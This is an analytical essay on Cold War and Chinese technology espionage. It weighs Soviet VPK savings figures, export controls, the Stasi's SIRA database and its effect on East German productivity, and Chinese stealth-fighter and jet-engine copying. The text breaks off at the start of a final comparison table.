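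The fund also did not cover many of the costs. It was for purchases, so it presumably did not pay the roughly 1,000 officers of Directorate T, or the 1,500 GRU officers abroad who collected technology among their other duties. East European services often worked in return for Soviet economic concessions to their countries. A separate programme, run by the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services, obtained production machinery in bulk and probably handled goods worth far more than the VPK's single samples.

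However, the recorded savings covered only part of the Western technology acquired. They generally excluded capital costs, such as the cost of laboratories that a ministry no longer had to build. They also excluded the value of having a better radar, or of having it five years earlier, which may have mattered more to the Soviet air force than the 35 million rubles.

Single purchases are no easier to judge. The VPK approved more than 200,000 rubles for research documents on American missile defence and more than 1.25 million for an American torpedo. For a machine that tested memory chips, it set a limit of 4.5 million rubles, according to the copy of the white paper that Gates sent out. Soviet engineers got the machine and copied its design, which saved several hundred person-years of work. Elsewhere the analysts equated almost half a billion rubles with over 100,000 person-years, or less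 than 5,000 rubles each. If the machine saved 500 person-years, the saving at that rate would be worth less than 2.5 million rubles, well below the limit. But the analysts also equated savings of "millions of rubles" from scientific conferences with only about 100 person-years. That implies at least 20,000 rubles each, which would make the same saving worth at least 10 million. The labour saved would therefore easily justify the purchase at the second rate, but possibly not at the first. Saving labour was also not the only purpose, since the ministry wanted machines of this type for its production lines.

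Philip Hanson, an economist who had access to Soviet files on military-industrial espionage in the mid-1980s, explained in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that Soviet planners rationed foreign currency because the country could not easily earn more and they were reluctant to borrow. A ruble's worth of dollars was therefore scarcer than a ruble for an engineer's salary, so a programme that spent dollars to save on salaries could cost the country more than even accurate ruble accounts showed.

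Not all the savings were due to theft, since the ministries also valued the public material that the collectors sent. The Office of the Secretary of Defense did not divide the 1.4 billion rubles between stolen and public material.

### Who had reason to exaggerate

The ministries that asked for foreign technology also reported how much it had saved them. A ministry that had requested an expensive document would have been reluctant to call it useless, and reporting large savings helped justify its next request. The collecting agencies, which received copies of the yearly report, had no reason to dispute the figures. The white paper acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but it judged these estimates conservative. There is some reason to agree. The ministries left out capital costs, and a minister who reported a saving of five years was also admitting that his engineers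 had been about five years behind.

The number of requests may also exaggerate how badly Soviet industry needed Western technology. Requests grew by about 15 per cent a year, which the Pentagon took as strong evidence of continued reliance. But Hanson described Soviet enterprises as eager for foreign machinery because the plan funded any purchase it approved. If design bureaus likewise paid nothing for what the VPK bought them, they had reason to ask for more even when the benefit was modest.

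The American officials who published the figures were arguing for a policy. The white paper called for strict control of the most important dual-use products, and evidence of a large and growing Soviet programme supported that case. It also listed equipment that Soviet collectors were likely to seek next. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, used the figures to claim that "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union", the Los Angeles Times reported. This policy aim may explain why the analysts emphasised that nearly every military project had benefited, though it does not make the figures false. Most projects had benefited only in the mildest of the analysts' four categories.

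According to an earlier CIA assessment, *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), Soviet reliance on Western technology had fallen since the 1950s and 1960s, and designers had become more selective about what they took. Some of the acquisitions it described as important were legal. For example, in the 1970s the Soviet Union bought precision grinding machines from an American firm, which enabled it to make high-quality missile bearings sooner than it could have alone.

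Public estimates of the savings were much higher than the Soviet accounts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* cited estimates presented to Congress that Western technology had saved the Kremlin "far in excess of $100 billion" in military research and development. Saving that much would take more than 150 years at the rate the ministries reported for 1980, about $640 million a year. The ministries counted only some acquisitions, and the estimate for Congress may cover several decades of legal and illegal transfer. But these differences in scope would have to account for a very large gap, and the VPK's records do not support the higher figure.

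The counts are probably the most reliable part of these records, because an agency either delivered a document or did not. The time savings are engineers' judgements and the ruble savings are calculations based on them, so both deserve less confidence.

### Copied chips and computers

Electronics is the clearest example of both the gains and the limits of Soviet copying. The Soviet Union's Ryad computers copied the architecture of IBM's 360 and 370 series. Soviet engineers also directly copied a widely used family of Texas Instruments chips, and from the mid-1970s Soviet missiles and other weapons relied on these copies. This was a substantial improvement for a country short of reliable electronics.

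Western machines mattered at least as much to the Soviet Union as Western designs. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, it acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, covering every stage from preparing the silicon to testing the finished circuit. Private traders supplied much of it. Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time used more than 75 firms to hide his deals, delivered equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Western lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, mostly because of illegally acquired equipment.

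This is the strongest evidence in the Soviet case that illicit acquisition can narrow a technological gap, but it is also evidence that stolen designs were not enough. A chip-making machine contains some of its makers' know-how, so a factory that obtains one can skip some of what it would otherwise have to learn. But the factory may not be able to build the next generation of the machine, and when Western firms introduce a better one, it has to obtain that one too.

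The white paper forecast that the overall gap in microelectronics would widen because complex chips take so much work to copy. In the model of lag described earlier, this difficulty raises d, the time needed to make a stolen item work.

Estimates of the gap after 1985 are hard to compare. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) put the Soviet lag in computer hardware at 4 to 10 years. According to Weiss, Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. If both estimates were right and measured the same thing, the gap widened a great deal in a few years, as the white paper had predicted. But the CIA may have been comparing the best Soviet models with Western ones, while Sagdeev may have meant the computers Soviet institutes could actually get and use. Sagdeev considered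 the lack of a Soviet-made supercomputer the most striking sign of backwardness. The KGB never obtained the designs for one, and Soviet engineers could not build one themselves.

Copying also let Western companies set the direction of Soviet work. Engineers who copied IBM's architecture had to wait for IBM's next design to know what to build, and got less practice designing their own. The Office of the Secretary of Defense considered Soviet industry adequate in nearly all important military technologies but dependent on the West for innovation. It blamed bureaucracy, secrecy and weak incentives, which would have existed without espionage, so it is hard to tell how much copying itself held Soviet designers back.

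The Soviet Union struggled to put advanced devices into mass production, even though it had a massive research establishment and the world's largest military manufacturing base. Its experience is evidence against a suggestion made by Kenneth DeGraffenreid, who had studied the Vetrov files as a National Security Council official. He suggested to Air & Space Forces Magazine that a country might no longer need an industrial base and many engineers to develop advanced weapons, and might manage with money alone if it learned from the United States.

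The same weakness may explain why the years saved in research did not bring new weapons into service sooner. Designers seem to have used some of the savings to attempt more complicated weapons, which the same factories then had to build. The benefit was also slow to arrive, because most of the savings recorded in 1980 came from long-term research for weapons of the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so some of the savings in the VPK's accounts must belong to weapons that never served in the Soviet armed forces in any numbers.

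### Export controls and doctored technology

The main Western defence was the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries. Its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. Firms could not sell anything on its munitions and atomic energy lists, while a third list covered dual-use goods that members could approve case by case. Hanson noted that about 40 of the 62 pages in the 1985 British version of the third list concerned electronics, computing and telecommunications. Delegates considered about 100 proposed sales a week. They approved advanced machine tools for a Soviet car plant, for example, after apparently deciding the tools could not be adapted for military use.

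Export controls pushed some Soviet buying into illegal channels. In 1974 President Nixon barred the sale of the most powerful computers to communist countries, and according to Weiss this left the KGB to steal what Soviet engineers could not develop. The shift is clearer with silicon. Before 1980 the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of the grade used for microchips. After Western governments restricted sales, it kept getting silicon through illegal intermediaries. The silicon case supports the prediction that a trailing state steals when the leader refuses to sell, although it concerns only one material.

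Controls still had some effect, since about two-thirds of the VPK's requests went unmet each year. Smuggled goods also cost more and might not arrive. In late 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven large American computers that would have helped its engineers design chips, but Sweden and West Germany seized much of the shipment on the way.

Vetrov's documents named more than 200 of the KGB's technical officers abroad, which enabled Western governments to act against them. Weiss wrote that expelling or exposing about 200 officers and their sources caused this work to collapse in Europe. But the white paper's analysts expected the VPK to meet more than 5,000 requests in 1981–85, up from 3,500 in the previous plan, which is hard to reconcile with a total collapse. Their forecast may have relied on records from before the expulsions, and the GRU, which lost fewer officers, had always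 supplied a large share.

The documents also included the KGB's list of technology it still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the agency supply some of these items itself, altered to pass inspection and fail later. By Weiss's account, doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and missile defence. Weiss called the operation a great success that the Soviet Union never detected, but he had proposed it himself, and confirming how much it achieved would require Soviet evidence of the damage.

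The best-known story about this operation is disputed. Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, wrote in 2004 that sabotaged control software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Former Soviet officials have denied it. Weiss mentioned flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion.

The plan could work without spectacular failures. Weiss argued that it would succeed even if a double agent revealed it, because the KGB would then have to doubt everything it had collected, including the genuine items. Soviet engineers who suspected sabotage would have to test each chip and check each drawing before using it, which would take up time the theft was supposed to save. The VPK's savings figures for 1976–80 predate the operation, so they don't account for this extra work. If its later reports counted doctored items as successes, they recorded some losses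 as savings.

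## What East German spy files show about productivity

The VPK's savings figures were estimates by the ministries that had asked for the technology. East German records allow a more independent check, because economists can compare what spies delivered to each industry with what that industry later produced. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) made this comparison for 1970 to 1989 and found that stolen information significantly narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany, although the gap remained very wide.

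### The Stasi's catalogue

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service. Its science and technology branch had about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. When an informant in the West delivered a document or sample, evaluators recorded the date, the source and several keywords in an electronic database called SIRA, then passed the material to state firms and research institutes that might use it. The database survived the fall of the regime largely by luck. In their 2017 draft, Glitz and Meyersson count 189,725 scientific and technical items received between 1968 and 1989.

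As in the Soviet Union, firms could ask for what they wanted. In November 1986 the optics and electronics maker Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. In 1988 an informant code-named Zelter delivered information on manufacturing such circuits, and another, Joker, obtained the technology for the chip. The Stasi had a branch office at the company.

Half of the 2,968 informants supplied four items or fewer, while the most productive one, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344.

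To link these items to industries, Glitz and Meyersson assigned as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 sectors, such as chemicals and motor vehicles. Some words, such as "object", matched no sector. One item had the keywords "chemistry" and "epoxy resin". The first belongs to chemicals, and the second to chemicals, plastics and electronics, so the item counted once in each of those three sectors. They placed 151,627 items in at least one sector, and about 100,000 of these items concerned computers, office machines and electronics.

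### Total factor productivity and the equation

Total factor productivity (TFP) is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Suppose two furniture workshops have the same number of workers and the same machines. If one makes 150 chairs a week and the other makes 100, the first has 50 per cent higher TFP. The difference might come from better designs, less waste or better management. Economists usually calculate TFP by dividing output by a weighted combination of capital and labour, so a sector that grows only by adding workers and machines does not raise its TFP.

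Gerhard Heske reconstructed the East German figures from internal documents of the country's statistical office. Officials tended to manipulate numbers when they published them, so the internal ones are more reliable. Heske could convert the figures into euros partly because many East German products had prices in both East and West German marks around the monetary union of July 1990.

Glitz and Meyersson's main equation, in simplified notation, is:

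G(j, t+3) − G(j, t) = β · S(j, t)/Y(j, t) + γ · P(j, t) + δ · G(j, t) + a(j) + b(t) + e(j, t)

- G(j, t) is the productivity gap in sector j in year t, measured as the logarithm of West German TFP minus the logarithm of East German TFP. The left side is therefore the change in the gap over the next three years.
- S(j, t) is the number of items about the sector that the Stasi received over the previous three years, and Y(j, t) is the sector's East German output in millions of euros. A negative β means that more information per unit of output was followed by a narrower gap.
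- P(j, t) is West German patent applications per unit of output minus East German ones. It stands in for each country's own research, because no consistent figures exist for research spending by sector.
- The gap G(j, t) appears again on the right because a sector that is unusually far behind may catch up whether or not anyone steals for it.
- The term a(j) captures lasting differences between sectors, b(t) captures events that affected all sectors at once, such as a rise in oil prices, and e(j, t) is whatever remains unexplained.

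With these terms included, the estimate depends on whether a sector did better than usual after receiving more information than usual, compared with other sectors in the same period.

### Did the spies follow growth?

The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), a short account of the article, points to the close relationship between East German microcomputer production and the intelligence collected about microcomputers. That relationship may overstate the effect of espionage, because a government that had decided to build a computer industry would have sent it both engineers and stolen documents, and the industry might have grown without the documents. It may also understate the effect, because the Stasi may have concentrated on sectors that were about to fall further behind.

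Glitz and Meyersson used two instrumental variables to deal with this problem. These are factors that change the flow of information for reasons that should have nothing to do with a sector's prospects. The regression uses only the part of the flow that the instrument predicts.

Glitz and Meyersson's first instrument used informants who were already active in 1970. An informant at a chemical company then would probably keep reporting on chemicals, whatever East German planners later thought of the industry. The instrument predicted each sector's later information from what these informants reported on in 1970 and how much the group as a whole delivered afterwards. It leaves out anyone the Stasi recruited later to serve a favoured industry.

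The second instrument used the departure of informants who had supplied at least 20 items a year on a sector, which deprived the sector of that information. The gap in output per worker widened after these departures, but the departures had no clear relationship with changes in the gap at the time. This is some evidence that existing trouble in the sector did not cause the informants to leave.

| Method | Effect on the log gap of one more item per €1 million of output | Standard error | p-value |
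|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.052 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Informants active in 1970 | −0.072 | 0.024 | 0.150 |
| Departures of prolific informants | −0.120 | 0.036 | 0.149 |

The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if espionage had no effect. Glitz and Meyersson calculated it with a method for data that fall into a few groups, here 16 sectors. All three estimates have the expected sign, and the two instrumented estimates show larger effects than the ordinary regression, so there is no sign that the ordinary regression overstates the effect. But neither instrumented estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so they do not rule out that the spies followed growth.

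### How large the effect was

A sector whose inflow of information was one standard deviation higher than another's received about 1.4 more items per million euros of output. Multiplying this by 0.052 gives a reduction of 0.073 in the log productivity gap over three years. If West German productivity in a sector had been 4 times the East German level, the ratio would have fallen to about 3.7. In a separate calculation for output per worker, about four-fifths of the narrowing came from faster growth in the East and the rest from slower growth in the West. West German firms seem to have lost little, probably because they seldom competed with East German ones.

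Glitz and Meyersson estimated the effect of the whole programme by simulating what would have happened with no stolen information. They concluded that the ratio of East to West German TFP would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. This is a percentage of the ratio itself, so if East German productivity was 30 per cent of the West German level, it would have been 26 per cent without espionage. The American Economic Association's figure of about 15 per cent is the same result expressed as an increase over the level without espionage.

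The equation also suggests that the gains faded. Its estimate for δ is −0.564, so when a sector's gap is narrower than usual, more than half of the difference tends to disappear within three years. An improvement of 0.073 would shrink to about 0.03 three years later unless new information arrived. Regressions on short periods tend to exaggerate such reversals, so the true rate was probably slower. Still, the pattern resembles the earlier model of lag, in which a follower has to keep stealing to hold its position.

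Several of the robustness checks weaken the result. Output is part of both the measure of espionage and the measure of productivity, so a bad year in an East German sector would raise its information per unit of output, and the normal recovery afterwards could look like a benefit of spying. Glitz and Meyersson reduced this problem by repeating the regression with output from three years earlier, and the estimate shrank only to −0.041. But when they measured information per worker or counted items, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Counting items is a reasonable alternative, since ten factories can use a copied design as easily as one.

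The result also depends heavily on electronics. Without that sector, the estimate for output per worker shrinks from −0.039 to −0.025, and its p-value, already above the 5 per cent threshold at 0.125, rises to 0.244. When each sector is allowed its own long-term trend, the ordinary estimate for output per worker barely changes, but the estimate based on the 1970 informants shrinks almost to zero and the one based on departures more than doubles. Overall, the evidence that espionage helped is fairly good, but the 13.3 per cent figure is much too uncertain to be taken as accurate to one decimal place.

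### Which thefts and which sectors

Relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gains. Stasi evaluators graded items from 1, the best, to 5, and Glitz and Meyersson filled in missing grades based on the usual quality of the same informant's material. Soviet gains were similarly concentrated, with a single set of radar documents saving as much as hundreds of ordinary projects. The number of stolen documents is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and a company that can identify and protect its few most valuable secrets could prevent much of it.

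The gains were also larger in sectors closer to the West German level. This goes against the simplest version of Gerschenkron's argument, that those furthest behind have the most to gain from borrowing, and fits the idea that absorptive capacity limits how much a sector can gain. However, sectors closer to the West German level may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their managers.

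A follow-up project examined individual state firms. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The Economic and Political Effects of Espionage* describes its results for 142 East German combines, which were large state-run groups of factories. When the inflow of information was 10 percentage points higher, output and productivity rose by about 1 per cent over the next five years and exports by 0.8 per cent. There was no significant effect on employment or the mix of workers' skills. In preliminary results, firms that had received more information were also more likely to find private buyers after reunification.

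### Whether theft displaced domestic research

Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the ordinary regression, 1.4 more items per million euros of output was associated with about 0.2 fewer patent applications per million, roughly an eighth of the average in electronics. Both instrumental-variable estimates showed larger reductions, but only the one based on the 1970 informants was statistically significant.

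Glitz and Meyersson interpret this as espionage crowding out East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis had drawn a harsher conclusion from the Stasi's files, that its scientific espionage was ultimately a failure. She argued that secrecy conflicted with the openness research needs, and that the country put more and more resources into stealing technology instead of developing it. The productivity results count against calling the programme a failure, at least up to 1989. But if domestic research was declining, some of the harm would have come later, and reunification came in 1990, before anyone could observe it.

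Patents are an imperfect measure of research, however. An engineer who spent a year adapting a stolen IBM design did technical work but had little to patent, and a patent application might have revealed the theft. Patenting could therefore have fallen more than research did.

### The return on the spy budget

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, reported that East Germany's 11 million euro espionage programme produced gains of 5.8 billion euros, over 500 times its cost. These figures come from a 2017 working paper, which also estimated the loss of productivity without espionage at 10.3 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent in the published article. The American Economic Association gives the total return in the published article as roughly 10 billion euros a year. Dividing this newer gain by the older cost would give a ratio of about 900 to 1.

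Neither ratio shows that stealing technology was hundreds of times cheaper than developing it. If the 11 million euros was an annual budget, it comes to about 42,000 euros for each of the branch's 260 staff. That leaves little beyond the expense of running the service, so the figure can hardly include what factories spent on adapting designs or the large sums the government put into making microchips. Crediting the whole gain to the spies therefore overstates their return. Any research that theft displaced was a further loss. Doubling the budget would not have doubled the gains, because most came from a few exceptional items that extra officers might never have found.

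### From productivity to power

Even with espionage, West German productivity was about 3.6 times the East German level at the end of the Cold War, according to ITIF. Combining that figure with the published estimate implies a ratio of about 4.2 without espionage. Espionage therefore kept East Germany from falling further behind but did not bring it close to catching up. In electronics, where East German spies were most active, West German TFP averaged about eight times the East German level over the two decades.

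The study also provides little evidence about military strength. "Military technology" was the second most common keyword in the database, but Glitz and Meyersson's 16 sectors exclude the military and aerospace, so a stolen missile design would usually affect their results only if it also had a civilian keyword. East Germany also collected technology for the Soviet Union, and any benefit to Soviet weapons would not appear in East German productivity. The programme could have affected the military balance more than the economic figures suggest, or less if most of the gain was in plastics and office machines.

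East Germany was unusually well placed to spy. Its agents spoke the same language as their targets, and until the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the Stasi could hide them among the many people moving west. Divided families gave people on both sides ordinary reasons to stay in contact. A country without these advantages would probably have spent more to get the same information, although computer networks now let spies reach companies where they have no informant.

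The Western embargo also made theft more valuable to East Germany, which had few legal ways to obtain advanced technology. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* acknowledges that the embargo and the planned economy set East Germany apart, but suggests that the results remain relevant to centralised states such as China and Russia. A central government can order its firms to share what its spies obtain. But a country that can also import machines, license designs and send students abroad may gain less from each stolen document because it has other ways to learn the same thing. Or it may gain more because its engineers are better prepared to use the document.

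## Chinese aircraft, engines and chips as case studies

China has had most of the learning opportunities that the Western embargo denied to East Germany. It has licensed foreign designs, attracted foreign factories and sent students abroad, and it has also stolen technology. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) wrote that no other country has used cyber espionage as extensively. They reported that Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters.

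Even so, they found that China struggled to build a fighter equal to American ones. They concluded that weapons have become so complex that copying them, by theft or otherwise, helps a rising power much less than it did a century ago.

### How complexity protects a design

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component has to work without overheating the others, shaking them loose or interfering with their signals. Gilli and Gilli describe the number of possible conflicts as growing exponentially. The number of pairs grows more slowly, but still steeply. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n components, or about 125,000 pairs for 500 components and 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but an imitator who has only the drawings does not know which ones do.

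The parts also have to be extremely precise. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar, and an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter inside a jet engine. Small differences in quality add up. Suppose an aircraft has 300,000 parts and a single faulty one would ruin it. If one part in a million is faulty, about 74 per cent of the aircraft will be sound, but if one in 100,000 is faulty, only about 5 per cent will be. Real aircraft are more forgiving, because many faults are harmless and inspectors catch others.

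Software makes aircraft harder to copy. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 had 5.6 million by 2015. The first stealth fighter, the F-117, had such an awkward shape that it needed software to constantly correct its movements, so a copy without that software would have crashed.

Civilian industry is less help in making military technology than it used to be. During the First World War, the carmaker Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the field. Today, military jet engines require machine tools more precise than any commercial company needs. The Soviet Union had a similar problem after the Walker spy ring supplied information about the quiet propellers of American submarines. Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make the propellers, so in the early 1980s the country illegally bought suitable machines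 from a Japanese firm, Toshiba Machine.

Much of the remaining knowledge is tacit. In the 1990s the United States began refurbishing nuclear warheads and found that it could no longer make a material in them, code-named Fogbank, that it had produced in the 1980s. The staff who knew how had retired or left, and few records remained. Recovering the process took about a decade and cost $69 million or more. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the original material had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important. A spy who had stolen every document in the 1980s would therefore not have learned that the impurity mattered.

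Recruiting one brilliant engineer would not solve the thief's problem either, because more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 and each knew only a small part of it. Mauro Gilli added in an interview (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*) that stolen designs may be out of date, contain instructions that outsiders cannot follow, or omit how the parts fit together.

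### The battleship and the stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli tested their argument by comparing two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a turbine-driven battleship whose main battery of large, long-range guns gave it the firepower of two or three older battleships. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade of experience building modern ones, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design. Yet Germany matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. German companies were making modern turbines by 1910–11, and six inches of Krupp armour protected a ship about as well as eight inches of a British firm's. According to Gilli and Gilli, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

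China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned the J-20 in 2017. The American F-22, which it resembles, had entered service in 2005. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 clearly inferior to the F-22 as of early 2019. Its sides, rear and canards (small wings near the nose) were easier to detect. Its engines could not sustain supersonic flight efficiently, and Chinese media reported faults in its flight-control software. China had spent some $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the WS-15, intended for the J-20, exploded in a ground test in 2015. Three years later, Chinese engineers had reportedly still not found the cause.

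The financial saving also looked modest. Gilli and Gilli cited estimates of $100–120 million for each J-20 and about $143 million for each F-22. They put the difference at 14 to 20 per cent, although their figures imply 16 to 30 per cent. Aircraft prices are poor evidence of how much espionage saved, because lower Chinese wages could explain much of the difference and savings in research might not appear in the price.

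The F-22 also took around 20 years from the start of the programme to entering service. Gilli and Gilli saw this as evidence that China had gained little time by imitating. But American engineers started with decades of experience in advanced fighters, while Chinese engineers had mainly produced Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Advancing further in the same time may have been a considerable achievement, and theft may have helped.

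The German case has a similar problem. Germany lacked experience with battleships, but it was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, and Krupp was ahead of its British competitors in armour. China in the 1990s had no comparable lead in any technology that a stealth fighter needs. The two countries' results may therefore differ partly because China started further behind, not only because copying had become harder. Germany also made little use of what it learned from Britain, so its success is better evidence that its domestic industry was strong than that its spying was useful.

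### When stolen data helps most

Gilli and Gilli think that theft can be useful. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019), they wrote that foreign data helps most when a country is "almost there", with only one or a few problems left to solve before it has a working product. The engineers who built the F-117 estimated that the last 10 per cent of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the cost. A country at that stage may need only the recipe for one material, because it already has the people and equipment to use it.

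This fits the East German evidence that sectors closer to the Western level gained more from stolen information. It seems to conflict with the American analysis of Soviet records cited in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019). The analysts thought stolen technology could save up to five years on a project in its early stages but only up to two years on one in its advanced stages. However, those figures concern the stage of a project, not the skill of the people working on it. Stolen test results might save a country with excellent engineers from choosing a bad design at the start of a project. The same results might not save a country with weak engineers any time, because its project would fail later for other reasons.

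Gilli and Gilli use the Soviet attempt to copy Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, as their example of a country that was not close to mastering the technology it copied. They wrote that Soviet spies obtained the designs but Soviet industry could make little progress with them. In fact, the Soviet Tu-144 flew at the end of 1968, two months before Concorde. But it carried passengers for only about seven months, while Concorde stayed in service for 27 years. The Soviets had difficulty turning a flying prototype into an aircraft that an airline could use.

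### What the critics disputed

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how military innovations spread, had argued in earlier work that the main obstacles to adopting them are money and the ability of armed forces to reorganise, rather than the difficulty of copying specific technologies. He had also warned that military technology could become more "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. Gilli and Gilli used him as an example of the view they opposed. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh wrote separate responses in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), which also contains Gilli and Gilli's reply.

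A central question in the wider dispute is whether a determined and wealthy state can overcome the problem by spending enough money. Mauro Gilli told Gady that this was the objection he and his co-author heard most often, mainly from political scientists. He answered that China had worked on low-bypass turbofans, the type of engine used in fighters, since the 1980s and had still not mastered them despite heavy spending. Some skills take a long time to learn however much a government wants them. His answer leaves open whether a state that persists will eventually catch up.

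In *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley, another political scientist, suggests that if Gilli and Gilli are right, the advantage of being first with a military technology may be growing. That would count against Waltz's expectation that competition makes rivals' weapons alike.

But Farley also suggested other explanations for China's slow progress. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he noted that export controls and intellectual property law keep China from much of the industrial base it needs. If so, China's difficulty is partly legal and political, and complexity accounts for less of it. He also thought that Gilli and Gilli had neglected the arms trade, in which a willing seller can teach a buyer things that a hacker would not find. Their article does include the case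 of Japan's F-2 fighter, developed with American cooperation when Japan led the world in many high technologies. The F-2 was no better than the American F-16C on which it was based and cost at least twice as much. Legal help from an ally evidently does not remove the problem, although one aircraft is not enough to show how much it helps.

Farley's other objection was that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that being second best in stealth may be of little use, because small flaws let an enemy detect an aircraft from further away, and an enemy who sees first can usually shoot first. They added that China had not built an equal to the F-22, even though a Soviet physicist had published the basic theory of radar reflection in 1962 and China had examined the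 wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999.

Their reply is convincing for a duel between a J-20 and an F-22, but a war between China and the United States would involve much more than that. The J-20 could threaten the tankers and radar aircraft that American fighters depend on, even if it would lose to the fighters. China may also have designed the J-20 for different requirements, in which case some of its differences from the F-22 are deliberate choices rather than failed attempts to copy it.

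### From taking engines apart to a policy of absorption

China learned how hard copying is through a legal purchase. After its split with the Soviet Union in 1960, it had no source of modern aircraft. *Buy, Build, or Steal* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011) describes how China kept building aircraft to 1950s Soviet designs, with small improvements, and used reverse engineering to fill in missing technical information. The purchase came in 1975, when a state factory in Xi'an licensed the Spey, a British jet engine, from Rolls-Royce.

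According to Cheung and his co-authors, the factory received advanced machine tools and test equipment and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training. It then assembled only ten engines, four of them from parts it had made itself. Rolls-Royce's advisers in Xi'an were not allowed into the workshops, and Chinese engineers visited them at their hotels to ask questions instead. The advisers explained that a factory learns to make engines by making many of them, but the Chinese side believed it could copy the engine by taking a few samples apart.

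The attempt failed, and progress came only after the factory and Rolls-Royce set up a joint venture to make engine parts in 1996. The Chinese version of the Spey finally entered mass production in the late 2000s, more than 30 years after the original agreement and long after the design was obsolete. China had drawings, machines, training and advice from the designer, while a hacker obtains only some of the drawings. China still took longer to master an old engine than Western companies take to develop a new one.

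Lack of skill was only part of the cause. The Cultural Revolution disrupted the industry, and the government gave priority to nuclear weapons and missiles. Its spending on developing another engine, the WP-6, came to 150 million yuan over 20 years, about 5 per cent of what a comparable Western programme cost. Cheung and his co-authors distinguish potential absorptive capacity, the ability to find and understand foreign knowledge, from realised absorptive capacity, the ability to turn that knowledge into products. Throughout the period, China had much more of the first than of the second.

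From the late 1990s the government paid more attention to the second, and its 2006–2020 science and technology plan made absorption a national policy. The policy has four steps:

1. *Introducing* means obtaining foreign technology by purchase, investment, exchanges of people, open publication or espionage.
2. *Digesting* means collecting, translating and analysing what arrives, and passing it to those who can use it. In 2006 about 400 centres with some 50,000 staff did this work, mostly with public material.
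3. *Assimilating* means learning to make the technology and combining it with domestic skills and parts.
4. *Re-innovating* means changing the design enough to produce an improved version that China can present as its own.

Espionage is therefore one way to carry out the first step. Cheung and colleagues rank it among the three most important channels for the Chinese defence industry, along with arms imports and open publications, but they say secrecy makes its value hard to judge. China probably chooses targets in a similar way to the Soviet Union. Weapons institutes appear to send requests up through their own chains of command, and requests for hacking went to a department of the army's general staff.

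The Su-27, a Russian fighter, illustrates the whole sequence. China bought the aircraft, obtained a license to produce it, and received training from Russian experts. In 2004 it broke the agreement, and through re-innovation it then built its own version, the J-11, with Chinese engines. The new aircraft was not yet dependable. At one point its engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Russian ones.

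### Chinese fighters and engines since 2019

The J-11's engine, the WS-10, has since become far more useful. Cheung (2011) noted that the industry had still not begun mass-producing the engine, although it claimed to have mastered the design several years earlier. By 2021 China was showing J-20s with an improved version, the WS-10C, and new J-20s have used it since. China no longer needs Russian engines for its main fighters. In 2023 an official of the state engine company announced that the main problems with the WS-15 had been solved, and observers reported that a J-20 flew with two WS-15s that summer.

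| Area | Gilli and Gilli's evidence | Situation by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
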